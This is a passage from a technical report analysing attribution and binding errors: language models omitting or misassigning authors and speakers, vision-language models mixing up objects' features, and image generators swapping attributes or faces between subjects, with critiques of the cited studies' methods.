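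The researchers also asked the models to summarise the context in which each quotation was written, without asking for the author. The models named the right author less often, and their ranking changed. Without the added quotations, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, while Kimi-K2.5's fell only from 22.5% to 16.4%. A model can often name an author when asked and still leave the name out of a summary, which Berman and colleagues call *suppression*. In their example, GPT-5.1 correctly named Alice Walker as the author of a quotation when asked, but didn't mention her in its summary.

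Suppression also varied by group. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of the quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. These omissions are not binding errors, and the researchers don't claim that a summary always has to name the author. Some may also reflect ignorance.

Models still omitted some authors who were named in the prompt, so ignorance can't explain those omissions. With the author named, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right name for about 4% of the first dataset's quotations, with little difference between groups. Llama-4 Maverick failed for 15% of those by White men and 26% of those by Black women. These figures combine missing and wrong names, but most of the failures were probably missing credits, because all the models became nearly perfect when the researchers added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the request.

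### Names on the wrong voices

Mix-ups between speakers are easier to see when all the possible speakers are in one text. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings from 115 California cities. One program turned the speech into text, and another separated the voices and gave each a number. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each transcript and matched the numbers to names, for which it could use clues such as a clerk announcing the next speaker. They prompted it to return "NA" when it wasn't confident and not to invent names.

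To check the results, two research assistants labelled 1,300 speakers in 62 of the transcripts. The assistants and Gemini both gave names for 960 of these speakers. Martin and Venugopal compared each pair of names with a test that allows for small differences, and 258 pairs did not match.

| Difference between the two names | Speakers |
|---|---|
| The research assistant gave only one name, such as "Rocha" for Orlando Rocha | 85 |
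| Gemini gave only one name | 16 |
| Same last name, different first name | 2 |
| Spelling variant | 30 |
| Completely different | 125 |

Gemini and the research assistant gave completely different names for 125 speakers. In 86% of these cases, the name Gemini gave appeared elsewhere in the same transcript. That is about 107 speakers, or 11% of all 960 and 42% of the 258 mismatches. The paper's main text attributes most disagreements to Gemini giving a speaker someone else's name, but this is true only of the completely different names. Many of the other mismatches aren't errors by Gemini, since it often gave a fuller name than the research assistant did.

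These 107 cases are much better evidence of confusion than the wrong names in AttriBench, because Gemini seems to have taken a name from the meeting and attached it to the wrong voice. But some cases may have other explanations. The research assistants were guessing from the transcript too, so Gemini may sometimes have been right. A name can also come up in a meeting that its owner didn't attend. And before Gemini sees the text, the program that separates voices sometimes gives two people the same number, in which case each name may be correct for part of the speech.

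In the other 18 or so cases, the name Gemini gave wasn't in the transcript, so Gemini may have invented it or garbled its spelling. Gemini also named 128 speakers whom the research assistants couldn't identify. Martin and Venugopal treat these names as possible inventions, but they don't report how many occurred elsewhere in the transcript, so some could be misattributions.

The distinction matters because the researchers next looked up the speakers in voter records. Before doing so, they checked that each name, or at least part of it, occurred in the transcript. This removes names that Gemini made up, but a name assigned to the wrong voice will usually pass because it does appear in the transcript. Likewise, finding a quotation on the cited page doesn't establish who said it.

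Such mistakes do limited damage to the study's main purpose. If Gemini swaps two residents who spoke at the same meeting, the list of people who took part stays the same. But anyone using the transcripts to find out what either resident said would get the wrong answer.

### Quotations in answers about the news

In the study by the EBU and the BBC, 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. These assistants could search the web, so they didn't have to rely on memory. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and some added questions about local news. The prompts included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible.

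Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems in 20%. These totals cover many kinds of error, so the 45% is not a rate of binding errors. For example, several assistants gave an outdated fact when they named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death.

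The journalists rated direct quotations separately. The percentages below are shares of the answers that contained at least one.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant problems | Lesser problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) |
| All | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) |

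The study used a single question to cover both the wording of a quotation and its speaker, so it can't show how many of the 128 answers named the wrong person. It describes several altered or invented quotations and only one clear case of a wrong speaker, but these examples were chosen as illustrations. One answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham had two invented quotations and an altered one.

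The one clear case looks like confusion, because the page that ChatGPT cited for "balanced and fair" correctly named Svyrydenko. In 87 of the 128 answers, the assistant misquoted something and cited the journalist's own broadcaster for it, so it had pointed to a page where it could have checked the quotation. But an assistant can cite a page without having taken the words from it, and the study didn't examine what each assistant had read. These 87 answers also include altered and invented quotations, so they don't show how often assistants confused speakers either.

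The assistants may have improved since these tests. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round of answers from December 2024 to 37% in this one. These figures come from 362 and 237 answers, respectively, and aren't specific to quotations. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the tests, but OpenAI had replaced that model with a version of GPT-5 when the study came out in October 2025.

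When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45% figure from October 2025.

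## Objects and properties confused when models read images

If someone shows a vision-language model a picture of green Ls and red Ts and asks whether it contains a green T, the model may answer yes. The picture has green letters and Ts, but none of the Ts are green. People make similar mistakes when they see a crowded picture only briefly.

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a search task from psychology. Each picture had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the pictures also had a target. In the easy version, the models looked for a green circle among red circles, and they never made a mistake, no matter how many circles there were. In the hard version, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially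 as the number grew.

A large number of objects therefore isn't enough to cause errors; it also matters whether they share features with the target. But the accuracy figures don't distinguish between reporting a green L that isn't there, which is a binding error, and overlooking one that is there, which may not be.

In another test, the models had to list every object in a picture containing 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each picture, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. The models made more errors when a picture contained more triplets.

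Showing fewer objects at a time helped. In a puzzle with three pairs of coloured shapes, GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85% of cases when the pairs were in one picture and in 100% when each pair had its own picture. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about a single feature rose from 86% to 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already perfect on both tasks.

### Why shared features interfere

A model could represent objects in two ways. It could have a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, so that the codes for "green T" and "green L" have nothing in common. With eight colours and eight shapes, that takes 64 codes, and nothing the model learns about green Ts carries over to green Ls. Or it could combine a code for the colour with a code for the shape, which takes only 16 codes and lets the model handle combinations it has never seen. But objects that share a feature then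 have partly the same code.

This makes the superposition catastrophe possible again. If attention averages a green L and a red T, the result is the same as for a green T and a red L.

Attention is also likely to land on the wrong objects. Suppose a model is looking for a green T, and each object's score is the number of features it shares with that target. The green T scores 2, while green Ls and red Ts score 1. With 49 of these distractors, the target gets only 5% of the attention, compared with 13% if the distractors shared no features with it.

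In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for both parts of this explanation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed it single letters in four colours and compared the activations. Similarities between the activations correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes and at 0.63 with that expected from separate codes. The difference was smaller in Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46). They then showed Qwen pictures with one target and 49 distractors, a third of which had the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. The model attended more to the distractors that shared a feature with the target.

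That fits the explanation, but looking at similar objects is also a sensible way to search. The researchers don't report whether attention went to these distractors more often when the model answered incorrectly.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, turned the trade-off into a formula. Imagine a model that treats two items as alike if they are close enough, and let *b* be the share of all items that count as like a given one. The model looks at *n* items at once and has to pick out the one that is identical to a further item. In the simplest case, its chance of being right is

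p = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (n · b)

If *b* is close to 0, the model almost never confuses two items, but it also can't identify which of two different items is more like a third. It does that best when *b* is ½, but then it picks the identical item only 75% of the time from two items, 47% from four and 20% from ten. These aren't predictions for any real model, because the formula treats similarity as all-or-nothing. When there is only one item (*n* = 1), the probability *p* of picking correctly is 1, which suggests that having the model look at one item at a time would prevent the confusion.

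However, a vision-language model doesn't have to average its objects, because it keeps a separate activation for every patch of the picture. In the image model that Huang and colleagues probed, the patch activations kept nearly all the pairings of colours and shapes, but the summary token did not. Vision-language models normally receive the patch activations, so the pairings may well be available to them. In that case, the errors would arise when the model selects patches and reads from them.

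### Positions that work like tags

Language models tag a name and its attribute so that they can match the two later. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B does something similar with pictures, except that each tag, which they call a position ID, stands for a place in the picture. A fuller version of the paper, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), reports the same finding in six more models.

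Suppose a picture shows an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and the model has to continue the text "There is an orange triangle and a". Qwen2-VL does this in three steps:

1. At the words "orange triangle", attention finds that object in the picture and retrieves its position ID (mostly layers 12 to 16).
2. At the last word, the model selects the position ID of the object that the text hasn't mentioned (layers 18 and 19).
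3. It uses this position ID to find the right patches and retrieve "purple" (layers 20 to 27).

To test the third step, Assouel and colleagues showed the model pictures of four objects and asked for the colour of one. They then swapped the position IDs of two objects, as Feng and Steinhardt had swapped the tags of Alice's and Bob's countries. They changed only the part of each activation that attention uses to find a patch, so the colour information stayed where it was. The model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

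In the Qwen models, the position ID mainly records where an object is relative to the others, rather than its location in the frame. When Assouel and colleagues kept one object at the centre of a grid and moved the others around it, the position ID changed with the arrangement. The result was less clear in the LLaVA models. Changing position IDs also redirected all seven models in realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. It worked at least 79% of the time with the best settings for each model.

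#### When the position IDs are weak

Position IDs were less distinct in pictures whose objects shared colours and shapes, and the models made more errors on these pictures. To test whether the less distinct IDs caused the errors, Assouel and colleagues recorded position IDs while the models correctly described pictures of clearly different objects. They averaged the recorded IDs for each place in the picture, then replaced the models' own position IDs in the harder pictures with these averages. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two kinds of picture this closed.

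| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, ID replaced | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

In the 2025 version, a similar replacement in Qwen2-VL-7B raised accuracy from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with sixteen, closing about half the gap in each case.

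According to the paper's abstract, binding errors "can be traced directly to failures in these mechanisms". The table supports a weaker claim, since most of the gap remained in three of the four models. The replacement also came from pictures in which the missing object was in the same place, so it effectively supplied the object's location. The result shows that a clear position ID helps, but this information could help a model even if something else had caused its error.

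These errors also differ a little from reporting a green T among green Ls. The harder pictures contained every combination of their colours and shapes, for example a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. So any wrong answer made up of these features names an object that is in the picture and that the text has already mentioned. The model has lost track of which object the text hasn't mentioned yet, but it hasn't invented a new combination.

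#### Where the position information comes from

Information about position seems to come mainly from the vision encoder, the part of the model that converts a picture into tokens for the language part. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* describes probes that learned to predict from an object's tokens whether it was first, second or third in a row. The same probes also worked on the background, where their predictions formed strips lined up with the objects. The language part adds its own position information to the objects' tokens, but this matters mostly when the encoder's information is damaged or missing.

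Strengthening the encoder's position information across the whole picture corrected up to 55% of wrong answers about where things were in ordinary photographs, depending on the model. This suggests that weak position information also causes errors outside artificial test pictures.

### Pointing to one object at a time

People can avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one after another. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether a model can also avoid them by "pointing", meaning that it writes down an object's coordinates before describing it.

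Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were trained on 2,000 pictures of 50 coloured letters, with questions such as whether there was a blue H. One version learned to answer immediately. The other learned to list the coordinates, shape and colour of each letter in turn, and to answer once it had found the target or reached the end. The training pictures had at most one target, while the test pictures had up to 50, and the test targets were combinations of letter and colour that neither version had searched for in training.

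Both versions were nearly perfect with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate with more. The direct version became less accurate even though a blue H should be easier to find when there are thirty of them. The researchers conclude that it hadn't learned to search and instead relied on statistical regularities in the training pictures.

They also say that pointing eliminates binding errors. The search test is poor evidence for this, because every test picture they describe contained at least one target. The right answer was always yes, so a model that mistakenly detected a blue H would still have scored a point. Pictures with no target and many similar distractors would have been a better test.

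Counting gave a similar result. After training on pictures with six to ten objects, the pointing version could also count 11 to 15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers. The direct version never had to give an answer above ten in training, so this failure may have little to do with binding. With real photographs, pointing still helped, but both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on.

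The evidence about how pointing works is stronger. The researchers studied Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point at objects. While the model wrote an object's coordinates, its attention concentrated on that object, most clearly in layer 19, although nobody had trained its attention directly. When they replaced its attention for one object with its attention for a later one, the model skipped ahead and continued from there. When they used its attention for an earlier object instead, the model didn't start again from that point, so it seems to keep some record of what it has already counted.

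In Qwen2.5-VL, a few attention components were found to do this. Switching off even a small number of them lowered accuracy sharply, whereas switching off randomly chosen ones had little effect. After the model was trained to point, it also attended much less to the distractors and more to the target.

A pointing model writes far more text before it answers, and the extra text alone might have helped. To check, the researchers trained some versions to write dots instead of coordinates and others to describe each object before locating it. The model did best when it gave an object's coordinates right before describing it. The coordinates may keep the model's attention on one object while it identifies the colour and shape.

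The method isn't ready for general use because each task needed its own training examples with the correct coordinates of every object. These examples are easy to generate for coloured letters but not for the range of questions people ask about photographs.

### Similar objects in photographs

InstaBind-Lite, by Xu and colleagues, is the largest test in this report of this kind of error in real photographs. It has 524 images containing 529 groups of three to six similar things, such as cars, cups or people, with 1,773 things in all. The researchers removed images with tiny or heavily obscured objects or uncertain colours, and the questions cover only position and colour (for people, the colour of their upper clothing), so the error rates may not apply to messier photographs or other properties.

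There are four types of question:

| Example | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| What color is the leftmost car? | 1,773 |
| Where is the red car? | 1,773 |
| What color is the car to the right of the red car? | 2,488 |
| Is the middle car red? | 3,546 |

The main measure is the misbinding rate:

misbinding rate = wrong answers that match another object in the group / all questions

The table gives the results for all seven models.

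| Model | Correct | Misbinding rate | Misbindings that match a neighbour | Wrong answers that match no object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 78.7% | 7.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 77.0% | 6.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 84.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 82.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 84.6% | 7.5% |
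| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 78.4% | 9.7% |

The five open models at the top average 19.84%, and the two commercial ones average 7.55%. In every model except Gemini, misbindings were more common than answers that matched no object in the group. The last column, like the misbinding rate, is a share of all questions.

#### Do the errors come from neighbours?

Between 77% and 85% of the misbindings matched an object next to the correct one. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. But most of the groups are so small that a randomly chosen object would often be a neighbour anyway.

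A row of *n* objects contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and n − 1 of them are neighbours, so the chance that a randomly chosen wrong object is next to the correct one is 2/n.

| Objects in the row | Number of groups | Chance of picking a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 391 | 67% |
| 4 | 98 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 40% |
| 6 | 8 | 33% |

The chance averages about 60% over all 1,773 objects. The models' figures are 17 to 25 percentage points higher, so there may be a real effect, but it is much smaller than "about 80% of errors come from neighbours" makes it sound.

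The type of question can raise the baseline further. "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" is always about a neighbour of the red car. Objects in the middle of a row come up more often in these questions, which raises the chance level to about 66%. A model that repeats the colour in the question will also always name a neighbour's colour. The yes-or-no questions are harder to assess because the paper doesn't explain how wrong answers were matched to objects. If the false statements in these questions use a neighbour's colour, every wrong "yes" would count as a neighbour error.

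The share of misbindings that match a neighbour also depends on which objects the models get wrong. In a row of three, the middle object neighbours both others, so any misbinding about it matches a neighbour. If models made twice as many errors about the middle object as about each outer one, and chose between the other two objects at random, 75% of the misbindings in these rows would match a neighbour, which is close to the lowest figures in the table. A breakdown by row length and position would show how much of the effect remains after accounting for this, but the paper doesn't give one.

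#### Cropping the picture

Xu and colleagues tested whether the other objects cause the errors by cropping them out. For each of the 4,261 questions that ask for a colour, they cut the picture down to the object in question plus a 15% margin and asked the model what colour the object was.

| Model | Misbinding rate, full picture | Misbinding rate, cropped | Correct, full picture | Correct, cropped |
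|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3% | 15.2% | 47.9% | 68.1% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8% | 11.2% | 62.2% | 71.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6% | 12.7% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6% | 13.4% | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9% | 10.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

Cropping helped the three models with the highest misbinding rates. It made no clear difference to Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL-Plus, and Gemini did slightly worse with cropping. A looser crop with a 50% margin modestly improved Qwen2.5-VL's results but increased misbinding in both commercial models.

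The results for cropped images also suggest that the misbinding rate includes errors that aren't misbinding. With the other objects cropped out, 9% to 16% of answers still matched the colour of one of them. A few crops may have included part of a neighbouring object, but most of these answers are probably misread colours that happen to match. No model named the cropped object's colour correctly more than 72% of the time, so misreading, or disagreement about what to call a colour, must be common.

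Cropping the images to show little besides the object in question removed more than half of LLaVA-1.5's misbindings, which is good evidence that the model mixes up objects. There is no such evidence for Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus. Their misbinding rates were no lower after cropping, so much of what counts as misbinding in these two models could be misread colours. The comparison isn't conclusive, because cropping also changes the size of the object and the wording of the question, which may cause new mistakes. The paper does show six errors that matched a neighbour's colour and went away after cropping, but the researchers chose these by hand, and all six come from LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.

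#### Listing the objects first

Xu and colleagues also asked the five open models to list the objects from left to right with their colours before answering. This resembles pointing but uses no coordinates or extra training.

| Model | Change in misbinding rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | −4.4 points | +1.5 points |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | −3.5 points | +2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.9 points | −2.7 points |
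| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +1.2 points | −22.6 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.3 points | −1.6 points |

Two models improved on both measures. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, gave over a third fewer correct answers, but its misbinding rate hardly changed, so the longer instructions must have caused mostly other kinds of mistakes. Similarly, Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL counted very badly when given the pointing instructions without the training.

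## Properties swapped between subjects in generated images

Unlike a model that reads images, an image generator starts from a prompt that states which property belongs to which thing, and it has to produce a picture that matches. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, give the example "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", for which generators of the time often drew a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo.

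### How a colour reaches the wrong region

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. A *text encoder* turns the prompt into one activation per token, and at every step each patch of the unfinished picture takes in information from these tokens. In Stable Diffusion, an early open generator, this happens through *cross-attention*, in which patches attend to words. A word's *attention map* records how much each patch attends to it, which shows where in the picture the word has an effect.

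"Yellow" and "flamingo" should have nearly the same attention map, but nothing in the model's design ensures this. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes attention as a soft mixing across the whole picture, with no rule that keeps a word to one region. A patch on the flamingo therefore takes in some of both "yellow" and "pink", even if it scores "yellow" higher. Researchers call this *leakage*. According to *MIFO* (2025), leakage also arises when patches attend to each other, so a colour already in the picture can spread from one object to another.

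The text encoder can add to the problem. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, which learned to match whole captions with whole pictures. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) notes that CLIP represents the links between adjectives and nouns poorly. If the activation of "yellow" contains little about the flamingo, the patches receive little information about which object should be yellow.

Sometimes a model links the noun, rather than the colour, to the wrong object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examined a model's attention on pictures of a carrot and an eggplant. The model linked the word "carrot" to the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot", but to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot".

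The flamingo example is ambiguous. Sunflowers are usually yellow and flamingos usually pink, so a generator that ignored both colour words would draw the same picture as one that swapped them. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studied this tendency to draw objects in their usual colours, using single-object prompts such as "a white stop sign", where there is no second object to take a colour from. Over eight such prompts with 30 images each, the open generator FLUX.1 [schnell] produced the requested colour only 36% of the time. Suppressing a feature for red and three related features raised this to 82% but destroyed the object in 14% of the images. "A pink clock and a brown chair" is a better example of leakage because older generators tinted the chair pink, and chairs aren't usually pink.

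Mazur and colleagues also found that the prompt has most of its influence early on. In FLUX.1 [schnell], which needs only four steps, the share of influence that came from the text fell from 90% in the first step to 5% in the last, averaged over 20 image features. Suppressing the features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the images, while suppressing them in the last two never removed it. Binding errors therefore probably have to be corrected early too.

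### Using grammar to line up the maps

Rassin and colleagues' method, SynGen, corrects the attention maps while the generator is running, without retraining it. A grammar program first finds which adjectives belong to which nouns. SynGen then scores the maps with a loss, a number that is lower when the maps fit the grammar:

loss = (distance between each adjective and its noun) − (average distance between that pair and the unrelated words)

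Both terms are summed over all the adjective–noun pairs. The distance between two maps A and B, each scaled to add up to 1, is

dist(A, B) = ½ · Σ (A − B) · log(A / B)

where the sum runs over the patches.

This example uses a picture with only two patches, the sunflower on the left and the flamingo on the right, and ignores the words "a" and "and". A word on the left has the map (0.8, 0.2), and a word on the right has (0.2, 0.8). The distance between two words is 0 if their maps are the same and 0.83 if they are opposite. If every word is on the correct side, the first term is 0, the second is 1.66, and the loss is −1.66. If "pink" and "yellow" switch sides, the first term is 1.66, the second is 0.83, and the loss is +0.83.

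SynGen shifts the unfinished image slightly to lower the loss in each of the first 25 of 50 steps. Making these shifts in all 50 steps blurred more of the images.

Human raters checked images for 577 prompts from three collections. The first has simple prompts that name two things and give a colour to one or both. The second has unusual prompts with up to three adjectives per object ("a pink spotted panda"), and the third has natural captions with at least two colours.

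| Prompts | Right object, Stable Diffusion | Right object, SynGen | Wrong object, Stable Diffusion | Wrong object, SynGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 59% | 95% | 69% | 24% |
| Unusual | 48% | 75% | 30% | 19% |
| Natural | 53% | 64% | 27% | 14% |

The figures are shares of all attributes. They can add up to more than 100% because one colour can appear on both the right object and a wrong one. They also overstate binding errors somewhat, since a green tint on a background that isn't in the prompt counts as green on a wrong object.

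SynGen helped, but on natural captions more than a third of the attributes still didn't appear on the right object, partly because about 34% of the objects in those prompts were missing from the images. SynGen also depends on the grammar program parsing the prompt correctly, and it raised the time per image from 4 seconds to almost 10.

### What has changed in newer generators

Some newer generators use a language model as their text encoder. *CCG Diffusion* compared one of these, Sana, which uses Google's Gemma, with Stable Diffusion. Adding instructions about where each object should go improved colour binding about three times as much in Sana as in Stable Diffusion. Attention corrections like SynGen's tended to help Stable Diffusion more than Sana. This fits the idea that a better encoder already links each adjective to its noun, so a method like SynGen has fewer errors to correct.

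Many generators accept photographs along with the prompt. In FLUX.2, the prompt, the reference photograph and the unfinished picture form one sequence in which every token can attend to every other. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, blocked parts of this attention to find out how information gets from the photograph to the picture. The photograph's colour failed to carry over in 86% of tasks when the prompt's tokens couldn't attend to the photograph, but in only 13% when the picture's tokens couldn't. So colour mostly travels through the prompt's tokens, even when the prompt doesn't name it.

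Information about faces mostly passes directly from the photograph to the generated picture. Blocking the picture's access to the photograph destroyed the person's identity in 77% of tasks, compared with 46% for blocking the prompt's access. Copying the prompt's tokens from one run to another transferred the colour 92% of the time and the person's identity less than 1% of the time. These tests used one photograph at a time, so they don't show how people get mixed up. But if faces and colours take different routes, a generator could plausibly get one right and attach the other to the wrong person.

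### MultiBind

Tian, Mao and colleagues tested this kind of mix-up in *MultiBind* (March 2026). They started with 508 real photographs containing 1,527 people: 118 scenes with two people, 269 with three and 121 with four. They made a reference picture of each person by having Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro redraw them standing upright with a standard expression. They also made a picture of each background with everyone removed.

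The generator must recreate the original photograph from these pictures and a prompt averaging 474 words, which describes "Subject A", "Subject B" and so on in turn. It should take faces and general appearance, such as clothes, from the reference pictures, but it must take poses and expressions from the text. Because a real photograph exists for every scene, the researchers could compare each generated person with every real one.

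#### The similarity matrix

A program finds the people in the generated image and normally pairs them with the real people from left to right. For faces, a recognition system then measures how similar each generated face is to each real one, where 1 means identical. The same system compares the real faces with each other, and the researchers subtract the second set of numbers from the first:

change = similarity of generated person *i* to real person *j* − similarity of real person *i* to real person *j*

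Here is an invented example with two people.

| | Similarity to the real Anna | Similarity to the real Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Real Anna | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Real Ben | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Generated Anna | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Generated Ben | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Change for Anna | −0.50 | +0.15 |
| Change for Ben | −0.05 | −0.40 |

The subtraction matters because some people already look alike. If Anna and Ben were siblings with a similarity of 0.40, a generated Anna with a similarity of 0.35 to Ben would look no more like him than the real Anna does. Here the real similarity is only 0.20, so the generator has made her face more like his.

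Tian and colleagues used these changes to classify faces, choosing the cut-offs that best matched human judgments. A face counts as the person's own if the change is at least −0.91, and as confused with someone else's if the change is at least +0.11. The generated Ben's face counts as his own and is not confused with anyone else's. The generated Anna still resembles herself but has also taken on some of Ben's face.

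The first cut-off is very lenient. A real face has a similarity of 1 to itself, so a generated face needs only about 0.09 to pass. The second cut-off could miss many mix-ups between people who look alike. If two siblings had a similarity of 0.50, the generated Anna would have to score 0.61 against Ben to count as confused, yet even Nano Banana Pro's faces averaged only 0.34 against the right person.

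#### Four patterns

Each failure pattern has a different arrangement of matches, which the table below shows as a matrix. Each row is a generated person and each column is a real person, in the order Anna, Ben. A 1 means the two match.

| Pattern | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Each resembles only the right person | [1 0 / 0 1] |
| Drift | Anna resembles nobody in the scene | [0 0 / 0 1] |
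| Swap | Anna has Ben's face and Ben has Anna's | [0 1 / 1 0] |
| Dominance | Both have Ben's face | [0 1 / 0 1] |
| Blending | Anna's face resembles both hers and Ben's | [1 1 / 0 1] |

In drift, a generated person loses the intended person's features without gaining anyone else's, so it isn't a binding error. Drift applies to one person at a time, while the other three patterns describe whole images and can overlap. The blending example also counts as dominance, because Ben is the only person whom both generated people match.

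"Swap" here covers more than an exchange of faces between two people. The formula requires at least one wrong match, with no generated or real person matched more than once. An image in which Anna has Ben's face and Ben resembles nobody, [0 1 / 0 0], meets that condition. So does an image that shows both people perfectly but on the wrong sides, because the program pairs people from left to right.

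#### Results for faces

The table gives the results for the six generators as of March 2026. The first three columns are shares of people and add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The last three are shares of images.

| Generator | Success | Drift | Confused | Blending | Dominance | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.0% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 25.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 82.3% | 4.9% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
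| Seedream 4.5 | 58.6% | 5.3% | 36.1% | 53.7% | 14.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 43.7% | 20.1% | 36.2% | 31.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| OmniGen2 | 41.9% | 27.5% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| HunyuanImage-3 | 38.7% | 45.6% | 15.6% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 11.6% |

Even the two best generators blended faces in about a quarter of images. A success rate above 80% is still possible because an image counts as blended if it has even one blended face, and most scenes have three or four people.

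Seedream 4.5 and HunyuanImage-3 fail in opposite ways. Seedream lost a person's own features in only 12% of cases, but over a third of its faces resembled someone else in the scene, either as well as or instead of the right person. HunyuanImage-3 lost the person's own features in 56% of cases. Its low blending rate doesn't show that it keeps people separate, since a face that resembles nobody can't be a mixture of two people. Common measures of overall image quality don't reflect this difference. On one of them, which compares a whole set of images with the real photographs (lower is better), Nano Banana Pro scored 80.5, HunyuanImage-3 81.2 and Seedream 81.5.

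The exact rates are less certain than the contrast between generators. In a comparison with human labels, a truly confused pair of faces scored higher than an unconfused one about 85% of the time. That was better than the results for two AI judges (69% and 61%), but the scores can still produce false alarms. The photographs are also small, with a median of 500 pixels on the longer side, which probably makes faces harder to compare.

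Another possible problem is that Nano Banana Pro generated the reference pictures and was also tested. Tian and colleagues repeated part of the test with about 250 people, using references from three different generators.

| References drawn by | Nano Banana Pro's success | GPT-Image-1.5's success | Seedream 4.5's success | Seedream 4.5's blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 85.6% | 83.5% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
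| GPT-Image-1.5 | 76.2% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 36.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 80.9% | 74.9% | 66.4% | 40.5% |

They conclude that the choice of references did not materially affect fairness. The three models stayed in the same order, and Seedream still blended faces most often. But with GPT-Image-1.5's references, the gap between Seedream and Nano Banana Pro shrank from 24 points to 9, so the main results probably exaggerate how far behind Seedream is.

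#### Clothes, poses and expressions

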